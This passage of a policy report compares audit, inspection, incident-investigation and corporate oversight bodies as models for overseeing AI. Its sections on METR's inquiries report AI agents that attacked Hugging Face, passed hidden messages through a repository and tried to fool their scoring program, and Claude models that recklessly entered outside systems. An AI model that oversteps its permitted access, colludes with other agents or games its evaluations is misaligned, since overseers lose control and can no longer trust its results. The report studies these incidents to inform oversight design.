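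The board now resembles one of Ribot's local councils. It has real powers over audit firms, but it keeps them only at a superior's discretion, and a change of government can change how it uses them. This does make the board accountable to voters through the SEC and the president. The president's control grew in June 2026, when the Supreme Court held in Trump v. Slaughter that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) reports that the Court left protection only for agencies with no executive power, and CBS News' *Supreme Court expands presidential firing power, overturning 90-year-old ruling* describes the decision as the end of a precedent that had shielded several independent agencies. The SEC's commissioners have presumably lost their protection too. The president could also fire the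 leaders of any new American regulator with executive powers, however carefully Congress wrote its founding law to protect its independence.

### Other inspectors whom their clients choose

International brands commission audits of the factories that supply them, to check for child labour, unpaid overtime and unsafe buildings. The brand pays for some of these audits and the factory pays for others. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of them. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid, when an auditor had inspected the same factory before, and when the team was less trained or all male. These are correlations, because nobody assigned payers or auditors at random, and factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the others in ways the data do not capture.

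Competition can make inspectors more lenient. In New York State, motorists choose a private garage to test their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) compared garages facing different numbers of rivals, using 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. This is a correlation, but the mechanism is plausible because the state limited what garages could charge, which left leniency as one of the few ways to compete. Adding more AI evaluators might therefore make evaluations more lenient if developers remain free to choose among them.

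The evidence on credit ratings is closer to causal because one agency changed who paid for its ratings while another did not. In 1974, Standard & Poor's switched from charging investors to charging the companies whose bonds it rated, as Moody's already did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before the switch, and the difference disappeared afterwards. Its ratings rose mainly for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit quality. A change in the economy would have affected both agencies, so it cannot easily explain why only Standard & Poor's raised its ratings.

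### Boeing, PIP and delegated certification

A regulator that lacks staff can let others certify products on its behalf. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compared nine audit regimes and found that governments tend to be more involved where risks are grave and a few companies dominate the industry, as in aviation. It did not measure whether government involvement improved safety. Even in aviation, where the government is formally in charge, much work can stay with the manufacturer.

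The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new type of aircraft in the United States, but it lets some Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees could approve designs and test results for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. The FAA could take back any decision, but to use that power well it had to know which decisions mattered.

The FAA did not know enough about a flight-control program on the 737 MAX called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing had made the program more powerful during development, and the FAA staff who set pilot training requirements did not learn of the change in time. When the sensor gave false readings, the program contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that excessive delegation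 had weakened the FAA's oversight. It cited a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did work for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to deceive the FAA, which made the regulator the victim. Boeing settled in 2021 for more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted the only individual charged, a former chief technical pilot. A judge reluctantly dismissed the case against Boeing in November 2025 after a further settlement. Congress had meanwhile given the FAA more control over which Boeing employees may act on the agency's behalf and made it illegal to interfere with their work.

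The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) needed a European safety certificate to sell its breast implants. European law let manufacturers choose a private certifier, and PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German inspection company. TÜV Rheinland could refuse or withdraw the certificate, so it had more formal authority than any AI evaluator has today. It checked PIP's quality system and design documents on eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. PIP was filling implants with cheap industrial silicone, which its staff hid before the inspectors came. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported unusual numbers of ruptures. Several hundred thousand women around the world had received the implants.

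A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud. PIP was bankrupt, so many of the women sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to act if it had evidence that something was wrong. It left liability to national law. The German courts rejected the claim that had prompted the ruling, but an appeal court in Paris held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The EU now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits to device makers at least once every five years.

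Koivula and Tlaie recommend the TÜV tradition, which began with boiler inspections after a brewery explosion in 1865, as a model for AI. But a boiler inspector can see most of what he certifies, while TÜV Rheinland mostly saw documents from the breast implant maker PIP. It never looked at the silicone, so its reputation and its power to withdraw the certificate made no difference.

### Examiners inside banks

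Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with bank examiners. American regulators keep teams of examiners permanently at the largest banks, where they read internal documents, attend meetings and question staff. Unlike METR's evaluators at Anthropic, bank examiners have a legal right to be there, and they work for agencies that can restrict what the bank does.

The best evidence that supervision of this general kind matters comes from 1983, when the agency that supervised savings and loan associations, which mainly lend for housing, moved one of its regional offices from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff left rather than move, and examinations in the region fell sharply. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compared lenders in this region with similar ones elsewhere. The less supervised lenders grew faster and made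 riskier property loans, and more of them failed, at great cost. Because the move had nothing to do with how risky the lenders were, it is plausible that the drop in supervision caused these differences. But the region included Texas, where an oil boom and bust affected property lending in the same decade, so this conclusion depends heavily on how well the comparison accounts for that.

A bank's rating also depends on which regulator examines it. Federal and state regulators take turns examining many state-chartered American banks, on a schedule that neither the banks nor the regulators choose. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi used this rotation to compare the regulators in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Federal examiners lowered a bank's safety rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, although both were rating the same banks under the same rules. Because the schedule was fixed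 in advance, this difference comes from the regulators themselves. Agarwal and colleagues found little sign that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. Weaker resources and concern for the local economy seemed to explain more of their leniency.

Both studies concern examiners who visit, so neither tests whether examiners should be stationed inside the institution. Most of what is known about resident examiners comes from reviews after a crisis. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much before the financial crisis. Staff described deference towards the banks and a fear of speaking up, and one said he had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting work. Supervisors did identify problems at Silicon Valley Bank, which had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed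 in 2023, but the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that they had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them.

### Findings that recur

| Finding | Where it appears | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers are more lenient when the people they check choose or pay them | Pollution audits, factory audits, emissions tests, bond ratings | Causal in Gujarat, though for several reforms together; probably causal for ratings; otherwise correlation |
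| Inspections with consequences behind them improve conduct | Financial audit, savings and loans | Probably causal, from natural experiments |
| Familiarity makes checkers softer | Factory audits, Andersen, the New York Federal Reserve | Correlation and single cases |
| A checker with strong powers misses what the company does not show it | Boeing, PIP | Single cases |

The factory auditors' results suggest that one way to limit familiarity is to replace individual auditors regularly, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires for lead partners, while the auditing organisation keeps its knowledge.

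Enron and PIP are well known because their auditors failed. When an inspector prevents a disaster, there is nothing for a court or committee to investigate, so individual cases can show how oversight breaks down but not how often it does. The studies of inspections and supervision are more useful for judging whether oversight is worth having, and their results are mostly favourable.

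## Incident boards and investigations after accidents

Auditors look for faults before anyone gets hurt, so they can judge a system safe when it has only avoided accidents by luck. An incident board starts out knowing that something went wrong. It cannot prevent the accident it investigates, so its value depends on whether someone acts on its findings before the next one.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

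The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress created it in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation, which also includes the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1974 Congress separated the board from the department, reasoning that investigators cannot freely criticise an agency they belong to.

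The board's investigators may enter the site of an accident, take custody of wreckage and inspect company records. The board can subpoena witnesses and documents and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Its inquiry takes priority over those of other federal agencies, but the FBI takes the lead if the attorney general concludes, after consulting the board's chair, that an intentional crime may have caused the accident.

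The board cannot fine anyone, ground an aircraft or write a safety rule. Its regulations describe an investigation as fact-finding with no opposing sides. The law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's conclusions as evidence, though they may use the factual records that investigators compile. An engineer who admits a mistake therefore need not fear that the board's conclusion about the cause will decide a lawsuit, although her admission may still come up in one.

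With roughly 400 staff, the board cannot employ a specialist on every aircraft, so it admits manufacturers, airlines and unions to the investigation as "parties". They supply engineers and may not send lawyers. This gives the company under examination early knowledge of the inquiry and some chance to steer it, so the board needs a way to discipline parties. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company gave reporters unpublished details about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. A few months earlier the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, had complained to senators that Boeing still had not named the workers who might have handled the panel. Boeing supplied the names soon after her complaint.

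The board mainly produces recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to each one addressed to the department, stating whether the department will adopt it fully, partly or not at all, and giving reasons for any refusal. Companies and state governments also receive recommendations but have no duty to reply.

By the board's count, recipients have adopted roughly four in five of its recommendations. That figure makes the board look somewhat more effective than it is, because the board itself judges which responses are acceptable and a recommendation can take decades to be adopted. The board began urging railways to install automatic braking systems around 1970. Congress required them in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

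The board answers for its own work mainly in public. Its members vote on the causes of major accidents at open meetings, and parties can petition it to reconsider a finding if they have new evidence or can show an error. The board's lack of coercive power limits court review of its work. The father of a young pilot killed in a crash disputed the board's findings, but in 2015 a federal appeals court refused to review them because they had no legal consequences.

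The president nominates the five members of the National Transportation Safety Board, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. By law, the president may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, without publicly citing any of these grounds, and Brown sued. The Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter casts further doubt on the protection. The board can argue more plausibly than a regulator that it lacks executive power, because it doesn't make rules or issue fines. But it does issue subpoenas and hear appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended.

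### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set up a similar body for serious cyberattacks. The Cyber Safety Review Board started work in February 2022 with 15 members, all of whom had other jobs. Some were officials from agencies such as the FBI, and others worked for companies such as Google and Verizon.

The new board had a purpose like the NTSB's but lacked its powers. It could not issue subpoenas, and Congress never acted on the department's request to give it that power. It also did not control its own agenda. Biden's order had told it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers entered federal agencies through a supplier's software. The board instead reviewed a flaw in a widely used piece of free software, and it never published a review of SolarWinds.

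The board's best work was its 2024 report on Microsoft. Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published an explanation of how the hackers probably got the key, later realised it had no evidence for that explanation, and corrected it only after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

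A board without compulsory powers can produce severe findings, at least when the company depends on the government as a customer and cooperates. The industry members brought expertise but also conflicts of interest. Heather Adkins of Google, the deputy chair, had to stand aside from the review of a competitor.

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this board, which was then examining how Chinese hackers had penetrated American telephone companies. The members never published a report on the intrusion. Because the board existed only by executive order, the department could dismiss its members with a letter.

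### What METR proposed in July 2026

No public body had a clear mandate to investigate when OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with software tools, attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR published a proposal on 28 July. Developers should log incidents in which agents act against the intentions of their users or developers and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes two groups of questions:

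- What happened. Investigators should establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They should also ask whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.
- Why it happened. Here the questions are whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

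To answer them, investigators would need to run the models themselves and recreate similar situations. They would also need complete transcripts of each agent's actions and reasoning, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for earlier cases. For a more thorough inquiry, METR suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggested narrower inquiries first, so that the public could learn the basic facts sooner. The NTSB similarly issues a preliminary report within weeks and a final one after a year or more.

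According to METR's own summary, the proposal also covers how investigators should share their findings. It became clear within a day what a developer would concede on that point.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of an investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out those terms and the results. The investigation covered seven questions. Six resembled questions in the proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The agreement left out whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, and how their training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's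 own investigation and planned remedies.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits, instead of the planned two days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they described the limits of this set in their draft reports, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. With the extra time, they corrected at least one basic error. Until the third visit, they thought a word that recurred in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was an agent's name.

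The investigators saw about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves. They also could not run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it for understandable safety reasons. METR's proposal had asked for that kind of access.

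METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had said they were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR also concluded that the agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Hiding the answer keys better would therefore not remove the motive for such an attack.

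METR did not reach a verdict on OpenAI's responsibility, but its chronology contains relevant facts. Agents had gained administrator access to an internal software repository on 26 June and were already using it to leave one another messages. Their activity caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI replaced the repository with a fresh copy and, on 7 July, approved a restart of its experiments. By the next day, agents were communicating through the new copy. Whether OpenAI should have waited longer is a question about its safeguards, which METR had agreed not to assess.

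The investigators were unusually open about what they could not check. They thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or altered messages on the board, or tampered undetected with their own transcripts, but could not rule out either. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They used free credits from OpenAI, which they valued at about $400,000. METR did not notice the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie.

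METR could describe the scope and terms of the engagement in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. For example, OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had over 100. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This statement is useful because readers at least learn whether the investigators think the cuts matter.

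METR discloses in a footnote that it was aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. It says this affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. The collusion models leave out such mixed motives.

METR had also published a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, according to its list of updates, about two weeks before the attack began on 11 July. The other model did most of the damage, and nothing suggests that METR protected its earlier work. But investigators with a wider scope might have had to ask what earlier evaluations had missed, and an organisation should not have to answer that about its own work. Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation for the same reason.

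### The inquiry at Anthropic

METR's second investigation began on broader terms. Anthropic had disclosed in July that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. On 9 September it announced a fourth incident and an agreement for METR to investigate, according to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent. Anthropic says METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and that employees may share confidential information with METR. METR can therefore look for a broader pattern, which its agreement with OpenAI ruled out.

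Anthropic found the fourth incident while it was assembling transcripts for METR. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. This is only one episode, but it suggests that preparing records for an outsider can reveal things an internal review missed.

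Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet and the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It conceded that it had relied on the models' own statements to make overly strong claims about what they believed. Microsoft's mistaken account of its stolen key was similar, but Anthropic corrected its own account within weeks, before METR had reported.

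The first eight weeks would have ended in early November. On 8 November, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* still referred to the incident inquiry as separate from a report that METR had just published on Anthropic's research. METR's list of updates showed no findings on the incidents in late November, but this is weak evidence that none existed, because the list also omits the Hugging Face report.

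### California's lawsuit

The Hugging Face investigation had not satisfied people who wanted an account of OpenAI's own conduct. On 30 July, *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called for a thorough investigation with independent auditors to guide further government action. Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry in September, as the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation that month, served OpenAI with a subpoena, and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

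Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He says this was a public nuisance and broke the state's law against unfair business practices. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI had set up its tests. The suit therefore covers the subjects that METR's inquiry left out. No court has yet tested the allegations.

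OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesman also cited METR's independent report as one of the steps the company had taken, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Commissioning the report is a sign of openness, but the report cannot show that the safeguards were adequate, because METR did not assess them.

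The subpoena seems to have produced little so far. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered with publicly available information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Bonta's office also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents and can question employees under oath.

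The suit could also lead to consequences that no investigator has been able to impose. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct in question, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A court might count differently, for instance by the number of people a statement misled. An order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more than the penalties.

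A lawsuit is slower and narrower than an investigation. The state must prove that OpenAI broke particular laws, and a settlement could end the case before the public learns much. OpenAI also has a strong incentive to contest facts that it might have volunteered to an investigator.

### Proposals for a statutory board

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams argued that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the attack. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had done so with OpenAI's consent. Hugging Face is a partial exception, since it published a forensic analysis of its own systems. But a victim can learn from its own records only what an intruder did there, not how the developer had trained or supervised the intruder. The two experts wanted a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, had the staff to examine the systems involved,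 and could work with organisations such as METR.

Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a similar body, the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. It would have five members and subpoena power, and would have to publish its findings and recommendations, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The board would not regulate anyone, but it could examine failures of government oversight as well as those of companies. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near-misses. The president would appoint the members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

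The bill is mainly about cybersecurity and focuses on federal systems and critical infrastructure. An AI agent that quietly sabotaged its developer's safety research might do more lasting harm than many break-ins and still fall outside the board's remit.

| | Who starts an inquiry | Can it compel evidence? | Who controls publication | Who must reply | Who can dismiss the investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
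| NTSB | The board, under a legal mandate | Yes | The board | The Transportation Department, within 90 days | The president, by law only for cause |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022–25 | The president or the Department of Homeland Security | No | The board, through the department | Nobody | The department |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI, by agreement with METR | No | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions | Nobody | OpenAI, by ending access |
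| California's attorney general | The attorney general | Yes, with a court's help | The attorney general, within court rules | OpenAI, in court | California's voters |
| Markey's proposed board | The board | Yes | The board, which must publish | No duty reported | Not reported |

METR is weakest in nearly every column, yet within six weeks of the attack it had produced the most detailed public account of how the agents behaved. It had the expertise, and OpenAI gave it access while the company's own inquiry was still under way. A statutory board would have to work as quickly, and would probably do best to hire or contract METR's people.

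### Whether investigators should be able to punish

People speak more freely to someone who cannot fine them. Pilots send their near-miss reports to NASA, which has no power over their licences, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. Markey's system for near-misses relies on the same idea. Protecting people who report would matter a good deal in AI, because the staff who run the tests may be the only people who know that an agent almost escaped.

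An investigator without enforcement power can also criticise the regulator more easily. If the agency that approved a developer's safeguards also investigates their failure, it may have to condemn its own decision in an honest report. And investigators who do not have to defend a penalty can change their minds more easily. METR substantially revised its report on OpenAI after each return visit, which would have been harder for a prosecutor who had already filed charges.

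It is hard to say how much of aviation's safety record is due to this separation. Aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades, and no country runs a similar system with punitive investigators for comparison. The argument about candour is plausible but rests largely on the experience of people who do the work. Nobody has tested it the way Duflo and colleagues tested the rules for auditors in Gujarat.

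The main objection is that the NTSB can work without enforcement powers because the FAA has them. The FAA can make a recommendation on cockpit doors compulsory for every airline. An AI board with the same design would send its recommendations to companies that could ignore them. One remedy would be to pair the board with a regulator. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for disobedience, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A separate board could then investigate, and the commerce secretary could be required to respond publicly to its recommendations, as the transportation secretary must to the NTSB's.

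Victims may object too, since a report that assigns no blame can look like a favour to the company. But the American rule keeps only the board's conclusions out of court, not the facts, so courts can still assign blame. Investigators and prosecutors can still hinder each other. A developer that expects a suit like California's will have its lawyers vet every answer it gives to METR, whose report lacks the statutory protection that the NTSB's reports have.

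The case for letting investigators compel evidence is much stronger than the case for letting them punish. OpenAI's consent was enough for investigators to establish what the agents did, but not to examine the safeguards. A subpoena may not be enough if a company can answer it with blog posts, so an AI board would need courts willing to enforce its demands quickly. It would also need a rule on preserving evidence, because a developer may delete a dangerous model for good reasons and the agents themselves may have altered the logs, whereas wreckage stays where it fell until investigators arrive. The law could require developers to keep a secured copy of any model involved in a serious incident, along with its transcripts, and to let investigators run it under containment.

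## Advisory councils and oversight boards inside or beside technology companies

Some technology companies have set up their own bodies to advise or restrain them before anything goes wrong. The law rarely requires them, and the company usually chooses at least the first members. For each body, it helps to ask who appointed the members, what they could decide, who could remove them, and what happened when they disagreed with the company.

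### Google's council

In March 2019 Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, announced an external council to review the company's AI projects, MIT Technology Review reported in *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). Google picked the council's eight members. According to Adams's *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week*, they could only make recommendations and would have met four times that year.

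Thousands of Google employees then signed an open letter against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*). Nine days after the launch, Google ended the council, saying in a note on *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that it could not work as the company had wanted.

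The council had no chance to disagree with Google, so we can't tell from its fate whether Google would have listened. Google's employees had no formal role but got what they wanted within days, presumably because the company needed them. They objected to who would speak for the public, and Google had no procedure for deciding that other than making the choice itself.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and is the main supplier of body cameras to American police. It founded an AI ethics board in 2018 and chose the first members, who then suggested others. The board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) explains that the board would advise the company but not formally approve products. Members could accept $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. They had to keep products in development confidential, permanently if Axon dropped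 them. In return, Axon promised to consult them before launching anything that raised ethical concerns. None of the board's six published operating principles covered how a member could be dismissed.

A coalition of civil rights groups, including the ACLU and the NAACP, told Axon's AI ethics board in 2018 that its work would have no legitimacy unless it put people from heavily policed communities at the centre. Several activists Axon had invited refused to join, some because of the confidentiality terms. The board conceded that it did not represent everyone with an interest in Axon's products.

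Axon's AI Ethics Board still had some influence. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*, Axon also accepted nearly all the board's advice on Fleet 3, an in-car camera that reads number plates. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University, provided the board's staff, so it isn't a neutral judge of the board's influence, but Axon did give up or change products.

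In spring 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced a far larger plan to station such drones in schools, with cameras streaming live video. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, told The Markup that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public without consulting the board (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June and gave their reasons in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). One of them was Miles Brundage, later the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*.

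Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one of those who resigned must have supported it. The broken promise to consult, or the much larger plan, seems to have bothered people who were willing to accept some armed drones.

### Whether resignation is a sanction

Axon paused the project on the day of the resignations, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The resignations count as a consequence under Bovens's definition because the company lost the endorsement of respected outsiders, which it valued. We can't tell how much the resignations contributed to the pause, because the plan had also drawn wide public criticism.

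Axon remained interested in the idea after the pause. In April 2023 it wrote of fitting robots with "less-lethal" weapons in the longer term, and in July it bought a maker of military drones. An Axon executive vice president led its new advisory council, which published no reports on its website. The old board's reports were no longer on the site either. Axon said in 2023 that it had not shipped any armed drones.

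Axon also returned to facial recognition in December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing cameras that could detect about 7,000 people on watch lists, according to an Associated Press article in Sentinel Colorado. Smith called the trial early-stage research and argued that the technology had become much more accurate. Friedman wanted Axon to publish its evaluations, but he could now ask only through a reporter, not privately as his board could have done in 2019.

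Members can resign in protest only once, and they lose their access when they do. Resigning also removes the strongest critics and lets the company choose milder replacements. Threatening to resign may therefore be more effective than resigning, at least while the company still wants to be publicly associated with the members.

Resignations can still help people who have powers the advisers lack, such as shareholders. A foundation that held Axon shares cited the company's bypassing of its board in a proposal asking shareholders to vote against the drones. But advisers can't count on shareholders to share their concerns, and Ryan Calo, one of the nine who resigned, concluded that law has to be the backstop.

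### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2020, Meta's Oversight Board began hearing appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. Meta, then called Facebook, chose the first co-chairs and picked the other initial members jointly with them. The board has since selected its own members. A separate trust pays for the board, and its trustees can remove members for misconduct but not for how they voted on a case.

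Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It can reject the board's policy recommendations but must respond to them publicly within 60 days. In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence, and Meta removed it. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but Meta refused.

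In September 2026 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a fake video of a local politician in Scotland, and Meta agreed to take it down (*AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, 2026). Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) reports that the board also called Meta's rules on AI-generated content fundamentally inadequate, but Meta was only obliged to reply to that criticism. The board's recommendations matter more than its individual rulings, because Meta hosts billions of posts and could obey every ruling without changing much.

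The published compliance figures overstate the Oversight Board's effect on Meta. The board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and reports that 74% have been implemented, are in progress, or describe work Meta says it already does. If Meta is right about that last group, those recommendations changed nothing.

Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 lists 21 of 89 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress, 17 as long-term and two as closed to further updates. The low share of completed recommendations may partly reflect which ones Meta still tracks, so it does not refute the 74%, but Meta assigns the statuses itself.

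On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta began giving users more precise notices when it removed a post after a government reported it as illegal, according to *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026).

Meta made its largest policy change of the board's lifetime without the board's agreement. In January 2025 it announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, which users write, and it loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April the board criticised Meta for acting hastily, outside its usual procedure, and without publishing any assessment of the effects on human rights, but the changes mostly stayed in place.

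Meta later asked the board for its opinion on expanding Community Notes to other countries, and the board warned of harm in polarised ones. In September 2026 Meta began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards ending fact-checking there. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* reports that the board urged Meta the next day to keep fact-checking alongside the notes. The dispute is still open, because Meta has set no date for the switch and ordinary users could not yet see the notes when the test began, according to ExtraDienst's *Meta testet Community Notes in Lateinamerika*.

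In October the board criticised Meta for "recurrent enforcement failures" around elections in the United States and Brazil. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that a day earlier, Brazil's top electoral court had given the company 24 hours to prove that it was treating both presidential candidates equally. Unlike the court, the board could only call for an answer, not compel one.

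The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't punish an unwelcome ruling by taking back money it has already paid, but it can decline to pay more. Platformer's *Exclusive: Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* cited unnamed sources who said that Meta had cut the board's funding in 2026, planned further cuts, might stop funding it after 2028 and was referring fewer cases to it. In May, the board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced enough funding for the board to operate through 2028 in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*.

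Meta did not disclose the amount of its funding for the board, which Quartz (2026) compares with an earlier pledge of at least $30 million a year. The board's co-chairs have also joined the managers of the company that runs it, which gives them a say in its budget. The people who judge Meta must therefore also consider whether Meta will renew their funding.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

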